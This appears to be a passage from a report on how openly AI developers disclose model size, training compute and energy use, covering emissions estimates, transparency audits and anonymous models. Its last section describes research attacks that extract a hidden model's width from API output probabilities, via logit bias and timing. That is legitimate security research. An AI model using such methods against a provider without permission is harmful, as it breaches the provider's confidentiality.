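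A month earlier the French developer Mistral had released *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a study of its model Mistral Large 2. According to the study, a 400-token answer emitted 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres of water. Google's figures were 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres, so Mistral's answer appears to have emitted 38 times as much and consumed about 170 times as much water.

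Part of the emissions gap in that comparison comes from the accounting method. Mistral used the location-based method, and applying it to Google too cuts the gap to about 12 times. The rest could come from longer answers, a larger model, less efficient data centres or different ways of counting hardware manufacture, but neither company published enough for a reader to tell. Mistral called its study a first approximation, partly because there was no reliable inventory of the environmental impact of making the chips.

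Mistral's total is even harder to use. Mistral reported 20,400 tons of CO₂ equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for the model "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage", under a label that mentions only training. The period is odd, since Mistral had released the model only six months earlier, in July 2024. Press accounts disagreed about what the total contained. TechSpot reported that model development and use together produced 85.5% of the emissions, while The Decoder attributed over 85% to training. If The Decoder is right, training emitted more than 17,000 tons, but if TechSpot is right, nobody outside Mistral can tell how much of the total came from training.

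Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called these figures more detailed than any he had seen from the other large AI laboratories. The praise was fair, but the other laboratories had set a low standard. Mistral proposed requiring developers to publish the impact of training and the impact of each answer, but its own published total doesn't cleanly separate training from use.

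### Estimating the emissions from training Grok 4

When a developer publishes nothing about a model, outsiders have to make assumptions at every step of estimating its training emissions. Stanford HAI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI released in 2025, emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. Epoch AI estimated about 154,000 tons, more than twice as much.

Epoch AI shows its working, which multiplies six numbers:

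| Input | Value for Grok 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million on H100 chips | Grok 3's training, with an assumed increase |
| Maximum power per chip | 700 watts | Assumed version of the H100 |
| Other computing equipment | × 2.03 | Assumption |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | Assumption |
| Average draw as a share of the maximum | × 0.75 | Typical of training runs |
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.49 kg | Natural gas, the apparent main source of power |

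The first five inputs give about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the last converts that to tons of emissions. An error in any input changes the result in proportion, so if xAI used half as many chip-hours, emissions would be half as large. The chip-hours are the least reliable input because Epoch AI bases them largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a method that uses the type of chip, the chip-hours, the company that runs the data centre and the region. For newer chips such as the H100, the method substitutes the older A100, which draws at most 400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. That alone would lower an estimate by over 40%. The method chooses the region based on where the development team works, although the chips often run in a different state. It also leaves out idle equipment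 and the manufacture of hardware. These choices probably explain much of the gap, though the appendix doesn't give the separate inputs for Grok 4.

The two estimates are also not independent, because Stanford HAI takes its chip-hours from Epoch AI's database or from developers' papers. If Epoch AI has misjudged the size of Grok 4's training run, both totals could be wrong in the same direction, so closer agreement between them would have been little evidence of accuracy. The figure of 72,816 is also more precise than anyone's knowledge of the true total.

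Grok 4 is not an isolated case. Stanford HAI puts GPT-4's training emissions at 5,184 tons. Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* uses a deliberately high estimate of 15,000 tons, partly to allow for failed training runs. Neither Stanford HAI nor Masley can settle the difference, because OpenAI has not published which runs it made.

xAI could settle most of the Grok 4 dispute with two facts, the metered electricity for the training run and where the electricity came from. Nobody would need the model's parameter count or architecture, and this weakens the claim that environmental reporting would give away a developer's methods.

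Disclosing the electricity used for training would, however, help outsiders estimate training compute. On Epoch AI's assumptions, each H100 accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts, including the surrounding equipment. Anyone who knew the total electricity and the type of chip could divide the total by the power per chip to get chip-hours, and then estimate compute. So a developer that wants to hide its compute has a reason to hide its energy use. Publishing one annual total for all training would make the estimate less precise and still tell the public how much electricity the company's training used.

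The energy used per answer reveals much less. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. One implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other about 3,600. If measurements of the same model can differ sixfold, a rival can't accurately work back from 0.24 Wh to Gemini's size. The discrepancy also shows that publishing the size would not have been enough to estimate the energy accurately.

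### Accountability and competition

Four researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly audit of what AI developers publish, make a political case for disclosure in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Billions of people use AI models, and seven established AI companies make up more than 35% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The researchers regard the information held inside such companies as a public good, needed for corporate governance, harm reduction and oversight. They find the whole industry opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. They consider several of these subjects ripe for legislation because they have stayed opaque for three years.

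Training compute is the only technical specification on that list, and the accountability argument applies to it. Compute measures how much a company is investing in a more powerful system, and outsiders can't determine it by testing the product. The argument is weaker for architecture, because knowing how many experts a layer contains would rarely change a regulator's or shareholder's decision.

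The index also shows how much an audit's results depend on what it measures. In December 2025 it listed Google and Mistral among ten companies that had disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, months after both had published the studies described above. This is probably because the index covers the building of each company's flagship model, while Google's study left out training and Mistral's covered a model from 2024.

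The same researchers dispute the claim that competition forces companies into secrecy. Within the same industry, IBM discloses nearly everything the index covers and xAI hardly anything. IBM gives enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. If competition compelled secrecy, they reason, it would affect every company, so the differences must come mainly from each company's own priorities.

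The comparison with IBM is only partly convincing, because IBM does not sell a model that rivals the strongest from OpenAI or Google and so gives up less by being open. It shows that an AI company can survive disclosure, but not that a leader could disclose its training recipe without hurting its business. The researchers' argument is stronger for training compute and energy, since a competitor can do little with those figures except decide how much to spend.

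Disclosure can also help competition by informing buyers. Mistral argues that without disclosure, public bodies and businesses can't compare models or make informed purchases, and that some companies need the figures for their own environmental reporting. It suggests a scoring system and wants public buyers to consider model size and efficiency. Such a rule might suit Mistral's own business, but a buyer choosing between two models that perform a task equally well does have a reason to prefer the one that uses less electricity, and often has no reliable figure for either.

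### Whether the numbers would be useful

Sceptics can fairly reply that size predicts ability poorly, so a customer who ranked models by size would often choose badly. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although it has nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Careful selection of its training data made up much of the difference. But on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the OLMo 3 model scored 78.1%, the lowest in Stanford HAI's chart, while the others scored between 91.3% and 95.7%.

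Size is also an unreliable guide to training emissions. Stanford HAI estimates 588 tons for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, 597 tons for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, and 8,930 tons for the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. DeepSeek-V3 activates only a small share of its parameters for each token, and the models' chips and power sources also differ. Mistral found that impacts are roughly proportional to size, but it was comparing the impacts of generating the same number of tokens. The number of active parameters is the relevant figure for that comparison, and a published total could mislead.

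The sceptics' point is a good argument against treating the parameter count as important. It doesn't weaken the case for publishing training compute or electricity use, which people want to know for reasons other than ranking models by ability.

Mandatory disclosure may often achieve nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require developers to describe their training data: the disclosures may not serve the law's stated aim, they may not be checked for accuracy, and even accurate ones may not change what anyone does.

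Their aim-by-aim analysis shows how the first problem arises. An author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs to search the training data, yet the laws require only general descriptions. Similarly, a law that sought to reduce emissions by requiring developers to publish parameter counts would be easy to comply with and almost useless, but a short disclosure of metered electricity, its source and what the total includes would match the aim closely.

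Shen and colleagues use American food labels to illustrate the lack of checking. In 1994 regulators found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but they later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because an outsider with access only to the model usually can't tell what it was trained on.

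Hardware claims are easier to check than claims about data. The reported chips, training time and electricity use have to be consistent with one another, and a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Outsiders could therefore catch a large lie about a training run. They would find it much harder to check Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, which depends on internal meter readings and a count of prompts that only Google has. Checking it would require an auditor with access to both.

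Disclosure is less certain to change behaviour, because companies can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because manufacturers faced little risk of a penalty for over-reporting. An AI developer could report median consumption when its heaviest users account for much of the total, or use market-based emissions figures to make its operations in a gas-powered region look clean. A fixed definition of what to count would prevent some of this.

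Shen and colleagues add that consumers can act on information only if they have alternatives. They may have none for training data, because nearly every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can, but they can choose between models that use different amounts of energy. Stanford HAI reproduces estimates that the 15 heaviest models released in 2025 use from about 5 to 23 Wh for a question and answer of about 1,000 tokens each. Few individuals would switch chatbots over a few watt-hours, but a government department running millions of queries might.

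Readers can also misunderstand accurate figures. One of those estimates gives GPT-5 21.9 Wh at its high reasoning setting, but this is an outside estimate for a long answer, while Google's 0.24 Wh for Gemini is a metered median over text prompts of every length. A headline calling Gemini 90 times more efficient would therefore be misleading. Experts make mistakes too. Stanford HAI's full chapter compares the yearly water use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with the drinking needs of 12 million people, while its web summary says 1.2 million. The underlying estimate, at most about 1.6 billion litres, would give 12 million people roughly a third of a litre a day each, so 1.2 million must be the correct number.

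Withholding figures doesn't prevent such mistakes, however. Masley describes an emissions figure for an old, little-used model that was still appearing in articles five years later, and that people still cite against today's chatbots. Journalists will write about AI's energy use whether or not developers help them, and without a current figure they use an old one. Shen and colleagues propose writing disclosures for specialists such as academics, journalists and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. Epoch AI and Stanford HAI already do this work, using assumptions in place of the missing data.

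Most users probably care only about how a model behaves, and that is reasonable, since someone who wants help with a letter gains nothing from knowing how many chips trained it. But many of the people a model affects do not use it. The Transparency Index notes that building data centres has strained electricity grids and contributed to higher energy prices, and a household can pay those prices without ever using a chatbot. Such a household would want to know how much power the local data centre draws, a figure that covers every model running there and does not reveal the size of any of them.

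## Audits of what developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what AI developers disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products. In three editions of the index, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored developers out of 100. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025.

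*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model as of May 2025. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* still described that edition as the latest (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*), so the index does not yet cover models released in 2026.

### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, and each yes earns one point. Thirty-four of the questions concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

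Thirteen questions are about technical specifications. Nine, under compute, cover the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the training time, the type and number of chips, who supplied them, the energy, carbon and water involved, and how the company divides its compute among teams. Four, under "model information", cover the model's basic properties (including size and architecture), a detailed description of its architecture, whether the developer derived it from another model, and how much time and compute it needs for a specified task. A company could refuse to answer all 13 and still score 87, so the total is a poor measure of secrecy about specifications.

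To earn a point for training compute, a company must state the amount to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated it. For hardware, it must give both the type and the number of chips used for that particular model. A company that trains on rented machines can also earn a point without giving any figure, by saying that it lacks the energy data and naming the cloud provider that has it.

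Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers. Seven wrote their own reports, and several others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. The team then searched public documents to write reports on six more companies, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, settling the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to make an initial response. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points.

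### Compute and size in the 2025 index

| Company | Model | Total (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
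| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

(In one passage the paper prints lower totals for Anthropic and Meta, 43 and 28, but only 46 and 31 fit its stated average of 40.69.)

IBM and Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, are the only companies that disclose the compute used in the final training run. They are also the only ones that disclose their energy use, their water use, and the compute used when research is included. DeepSeek comes third, with four points out of nine for disclosing its training time, chips, compute provider and internal allocation of compute.

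Nine companies earned the point for naming their compute provider. Google, Amazon, xAI and Alibaba earned no other compute points, and each named itself as the provider. Google's statement that it trained Gemini on its own computers earned as many points as disclosing the number of operations would have.

The two most open companies also build fairly cheap models. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer put its total at $7–8 million. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, on a huge body of general data, before the developer tunes the model for its users.) Wan and colleagues note that the models that used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, are the ones whose developers disclose least about it. This pattern is what the commercial argument for secrecy would lead us to expect.

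Some of the index's results also suggest that a company's position in the market affects its openness at least as much as its own priorities do, which counts against the researchers' view that priorities matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same mark on 85 of the 100 questions, and DeepSeek and Alibaba on 88. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest this may be because business customers take on some of a model's risks and ask more questions.

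Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on model information. Anthropic scored one point, for stating what its model derives from, and none for size or architecture. All five companies with an open-weight flagship (IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) earned the points for size and architecture, details anyone could have worked out from the released files. Writer was the only company with a closed model to disclose the model's basic properties. The model-information score therefore depends mostly on whether a company released its weights, and the compute score is a better sign of how willing it is to disclose.

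### Disclosures that stopped, and the reasons companies gave

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer with one of the highest totals, disclosed less about its computing in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours, with emissions between 2 and 300 tons of CO₂ equivalent. For its 2025 model it gave none of these figures and pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes instead. It also described its hardware less precisely. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPUs, while in 2025 it said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

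OpenAI disclosed in the 2024 index that Microsoft Azure supplied its compute, but in 2025 it named no provider. A rival could do almost nothing with the provider's name, so OpenAI seems to have withheld it more out of habit than to protect a competitive advantage, as with GPT-4's training compute.

Two companies explained their refusals. Anthropic answered 27 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage. Google said that a model's FLOP and parameter counts, combined with its architecture and a summary of its training data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach."

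Google is right that these figures reveal more in combination, because the counting formula links them. But that is only a reason to withhold enough of them that nobody can work out the rest. If Google published only its training compute, to the one significant figure the index asks for, a competitor would learn roughly the product of Gemini's active parameters and training tokens, but could not separate the two. Google's reply addresses the figures as a set and doesn't explain why it can't publish one of them.

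### How much the fall in the average means

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that the average score has fallen 17 points since 2024. A large part of the decline comes from a change in the list of companies. Four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, and the developer with the top score of 85 in 2024 was no longer on the list. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 to 49.

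That smaller figure also averages out large differences between developers. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the average for the other seven fell from 54 to 39. Scores did drop sharply among the larger developers, with Mistral losing 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

The questions also changed between 2024 and 2025. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the rest by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter because the team thought it had been giving points for useless answers. A company that published the same facts in both years could have lost points, so the cases of AI21 Labs and OpenAI are better evidence of growing secrecy than the averages.

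Scores also depend on how much a company takes part in the audit. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that left the reporting to the team averaged 25. Part of the reason is that companies that write reports are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues looked at six questions that a company can only satisfy by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or a log of changes. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so much of the difference probably comes from writing the report. Anthropic came fourth without writing one, but it answered the team's questions at length.

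A developer can lose a point even when it publishes a more useful figure. In 2024 Meta earned the point for hardware by saying that it had used 16,000 A100 chips. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million chip-hours on H100s for its Llama 4 models and lost the point, because it no longer gave the number of chips. But chip-hours are more useful for estimating compute, since an estimate from a chip count also requires knowing how long the chips ran. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, so at the usual 30–50% utilisation, Meta's figure gives roughly 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

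The paper discloses that some members of the team had interests in the companies or policies involved. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that they had settled all the scores before then, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, reviewed his contributions. Google's scores don't look generous, at one point out of nine for compute and none for model information. Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the paper compares the scores of companies that signed the code with those of companies that didn't. Anyone can check the individual marks in the published reports for each company.

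### Successive releases of open models

A yearly index of flagship models can't show whether a developer keeps up its disclosures from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) applied 24 of the index's questions to 41 open models or groups of models from 17 families. The audit was limited to pretraining and to documents available at the time. Developers had released little beyond the weights for 27 of the entries. For the other 14, they had also released training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them.

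ChatGPT provisionally scored each item, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so there is no independent measure of how reliable the scores are. The two audits also don't always match. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 points for training time and compute provider, while Islam and Zaman gave neither to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. The narrower scope of the second audit may explain this.

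Models that released only their weights scored between 1 and 10 out of 24, and fully open models scored between 14 and 18. Only two of the 41 models met the criterion for training compute, which were OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI and Cerebras-GPT from the chip maker Cerebras. Nineteen met the criterion for the type and number of chips.

The criterion for compute is strict enough to exclude some useful figures. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it got no point because Meta didn't explain how it had measured or estimated the number. Compute can also be estimated for most other open models. Of the 27 models with open weights alone, 23 met the criterion for the size of their training data, and anyone can find the number of active parameters in such a model's files and put both numbers into the counting formula. This estimate from published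 facts will be too low if the developer trained on the same text more than once. A zero for compute therefore means much less for these models than for a closed model such as OpenAI's o3.

Islam and Zaman then compared consecutive releases in ten model families. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. In total, the later models met 28 criteria that the earlier ones had not, and failed 38 that the earlier ones had met.

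An unchanged total score can hide a loss of information, because points gained on one question offset points lost on another. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained points for information on web crawling, the subject mix of its data, and its chips, and lost them for training compute, compute provider, and whether it derived from another model.

The effect is less common than the audit's emphasis might suggest, occurring in three of the 13 comparisons in which the total held steady or rose. It occurred in one of the seven comparisons with an unchanged total, and no individual answer changed in the other six. Two of the six rising scores also hid losses, for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3.

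DeepSeek's scores fell more steadily. Its first three entries all scored 6, and then DeepSeek-V3 scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash, from 2026, scored 3. DeepSeek-V3 gained the point for chips but lost two points awarded for explaining how the company had prepared its data. V3.2 lost the point for chips, and V4-Flash lost the one for stating whether it was derived from another model.

None of this proves that DeepSeek withdrew anything. The earlier documents are still public, and a model loses a point if its report doesn't state that an earlier description still applies. As an easy remedy, Islam and Zaman suggest that each release list the earlier descriptions that still hold and those that have changed.

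### What developers disclosed by late 2026

The findings below come from the two audits and from more recent coverage of Anthropic and Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker. Some of the evidence on closed models dates from 2025.

| Developer | Size and architecture | Training compute and hardware | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | o3 (2025) |
| Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Claude Opus 5 (2026) for size, Claude 4 (2025) for compute |
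| Google (Gemini) | Undisclosed | Only that it uses its own computers | Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
| Google (Gemma) | Public | Type and number of chips | Gemma 3 (2025) |
| Meta | Public | Type of chip and chip-hours | Llama 4 (2025) |
| xAI | Undisclosed | Only that it uses its own computers | Grok 3 (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Public | None for the latest model, chips and hours for V3 | V4-Flash (2026) |
| Alibaba | Public | Only that it uses its own computers | Qwen 3 (2025) |
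| Xiaomi | Public | Time and cost of one training stage | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) |

Anthropic's practice has not changed much since the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic did say in broad terms that it trained the model on public and proprietary data and on text generated by other models, deliberately left out cybersecurity tasks, and tuned the model to follow a written set of values. The model's knowledge runs to May 2026. These facts help a customer guess where the model will do badly, but they don't help anyone estimate its size or compute.

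OpenAI publishes a great deal of text. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares the documents developers release with their models, covers nine OpenAI models from April 2025 to September 2026 and lists the GPT-6 Astra document at 28,000 words. The site presents these documents as evidence on abilities and safety, the main subjects of OpenAI's reports since GPT-4. One of the nine models, o3, came with a system card but scored nothing for compute or model information in the index.

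Google hides the size of Gemini, which it sells, but anyone can count the parameters of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Google's documentation of Gemma has become less complete, though. Gemma 3 kept the point that Gemma 2 had earned for chips but lost the points for compute provider and size of the training data. Without the amount of data, outsiders can't use the counting formula and have to rely on the information about chips.

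Meta's disclosure has declined the most. Its first Llama report, from 2023, listed seven named data sources and the share of each. Llama 4 had no technical report, only shorter documents. Meta's newer Muse models came out after the period the index covers, and Islam and Zaman didn't include them. The only compute fact xAI earned credit for disclosing was that it owns its machines, though Elon Musk has publicly commented on the size of some of its models.

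A developer's score can depend heavily on whether its flagship model is open or closed. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18 when its flagship changed from an open model to the closed Mistral Medium 3. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral has since released the weights of Mistral Large 4, and that the Chinese company Moonshot has released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

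Chinese open-weight developers now reveal more about size than any leading American laboratory does for its best model. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's September 2026 model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Xiaomi also said that an expanded stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, took under six days and cost $2.62 million. It published the software for that stage and about 7,000 of the practice tasks.

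Publishing all this hasn't stopped Xiaomi from competing with closed models. Franzen's *Better than DeepSeek* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's model scored 46 on a combined index of abilities from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 44 for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. The strongest models are still closed, however. In Artificial Analysis's ranking for 1 September, before Xiaomi's release, the top four were closed and the next four open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The leading companies hide their specifications while those trying to catch up publish them, which suggests that openness is partly a way for challengers to win users.

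Open-weight developers also keep secrets, but about their data. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative, a body that defines open-source software, requires for open-source AI. The 14 fully open entries in the October audit show that developers can publish this information, though most of those models come from research groups rather than leading companies. The source of training text can also matter to competitors. Anthropic has accused Xiaomi of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and a parameter count can't establish whether it did.

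### Models without a named maker

Some developers have stated a model's size while hiding their own name, the reverse of the usual practice. On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Its profile listed one trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of a million tokens. When Reuters journalists asked the chatbot who had made it, it answered that it knew only its name, size and context window length, according to The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s*.

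A week after Hunter Alpha appeared, Xiaomi said that it was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. Many people had guessed that it was V4, DeepSeek's next model, which had not come out yet. Chinese media expected V4 to have similar specifications, and the model gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. The head of Xiaomi's AI team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek.

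The guess that DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha was wrong because the published specifications fitted more than one company. Several laboratories build models of about a trillion parameters, so the parameter count does little to identify the maker. Some users got closer by trying the model. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* quotes one who thought it too weak to be DeepSeek's.

The stated size appears to have been accurate, since NDTV Profit's *Xiaomi Launches Powerful AI Model MiMo-V2 Pro With 1 Trillion Parametres* gives a trillion total parameters for the official version. But while the model was anonymous, nobody could check the figure or hold anyone responsible for it. The profile also left out the number of active parameters, which is a better guide to running cost than the total.

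Xiaomi evidently saw no harm in disclosing the model's size even while hiding its origin. *Mystery behind 'Hunter Alpha' AI model revealed* (Panda, 2026) explains the anonymity as a way to collect honest feedback from users before the official launch. NDTV adds that a developer can fix a model's faults before putting its reputation behind it. Both are reasons to hide the developer's name for a short time. Another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, appeared in February 2026, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed five days later that it was part of its GLM-5 system.

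Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026, free to use and with a million-token context window. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that its unnamed provider keeps every prompt users send, and nobody had established who that provider was. A developer who pastes a company's code into such a model would have good reason to ask who was storing the code, but would learn nothing useful from the model's parameter count.

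## Estimating a hidden model's size from its prices, speed and answers

When a developer sells access to a model but withholds its size, outsiders can estimate the size from the service. Some have used the probabilities that a service reports alongside its answers, and others have used the price and speed of the answers or the facts that a model can recall. In 2026 the best-documented estimates for the leading closed models could still be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

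### Output probabilities and a model's width

At its last step, a transformer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The list of scores is z = Wx, where x is the list of h numbers that represents a token, h is the model's width, and W is a table of parameters with one row per vocabulary token and h columns. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while widths are usually a few thousand.

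The output z has 100,000 entries, but it is computed from only h numbers, so every z the model can produce is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If the width h were 2 and the vocabulary 3, all the outputs would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and anyone with two independent outputs could write every other one as a combination of them. With a width of 4,096, the same is true after 4,096 independent outputs. An outsider can therefore find the width by counting how many outputs it takes before every new one is a combination of earlier ones.

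In March 2024, two teams independently showed how to find a model's width, h, from its outputs: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Rounding means no real output is an exact combination of earlier ones, so both teams used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how much each contributes. The contributions drop to almost nothing after the h-th direction. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and got the width right, or one short, for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

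OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, for instance to stop the model from using a word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token the model would otherwise have picked. Subtracting the bias gave the four original scores relative to that token. They repeated this until they had as many scores as they needed. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments and confirmed all five widths.

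| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 |

Carlini and colleagues published the first three widths because OpenAI had retired those models and disclosure could no longer do harm. By contrast, OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute.

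Finlayson and colleagues estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 of its outputs. The outputs appeared to have between 4,600 and 4,650 independent dimensions. The researchers guessed that the model's real width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs in the sample would have raised the count. Most open models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about that many active ones.

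Deriving the model's size from its width is the weak step. A model with GPT-3's design has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. A width of 4,096 with 32 layers, a common combination, gives 6.4 billion parameters, but the same width with GPT-3's 96 layers gives 19 billion. A mixture of experts could have a much larger total than either. Outsiders can measure the width precisely, but to get a size from it they have to assume that the model is built like those of other developers.

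OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. By 2026, most commercial providers revealed only the probability of the token the model chose and no longer let customers bias token scores, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

When providers closed this leak, they protected a number of modest commercial value but removed a way for customers to check on them. Finlayson and colleagues, who preferred to think of the leak as a feature, had pointed out that the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, because it changes whenever the final layer's parameters change. A customer could have used this signature to catch a provider swapping or retraining a model without notice, a problem Afridi and colleagues describe for researchers trying to repeat an experiment.

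Ellis and colleagues show that the newer restrictions don't hide everything. Their attack, NightVision, sends the same prompt up to a million times with the randomness setting high and records the probability of each token that comes up. The prompts are odd mixtures of scripts, emoji and mathematical symbols, because unfamiliar text makes a model spread its predictions across many tokens. NightVision repeats this for thousands of prompts, keeps only the tokens that came up for nearly all of them, and runs the same kind of analysis on this smaller table of probabilities.

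To get the number of layers, NightVision times the model on long prompts and uses the relation

delay ≈ β × layers × (prompt length)² × width + α

where α and β come from timing open models whose layers and width anyone can look up. The layers and width then go into a size formula like the one above.

Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% when Ellis and colleagues used the true width. When they used their own estimate of the width, the estimated total size was off by about 65%. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%.

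The attack is also expensive. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. That is 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues needs. The largest model in the test had 30 billion parameters, and Ellis and colleagues have not tried the timing step on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them. For leading closed models, NightVision so far serves more as a warning to providers than as a way to measure size.

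### Price and speed

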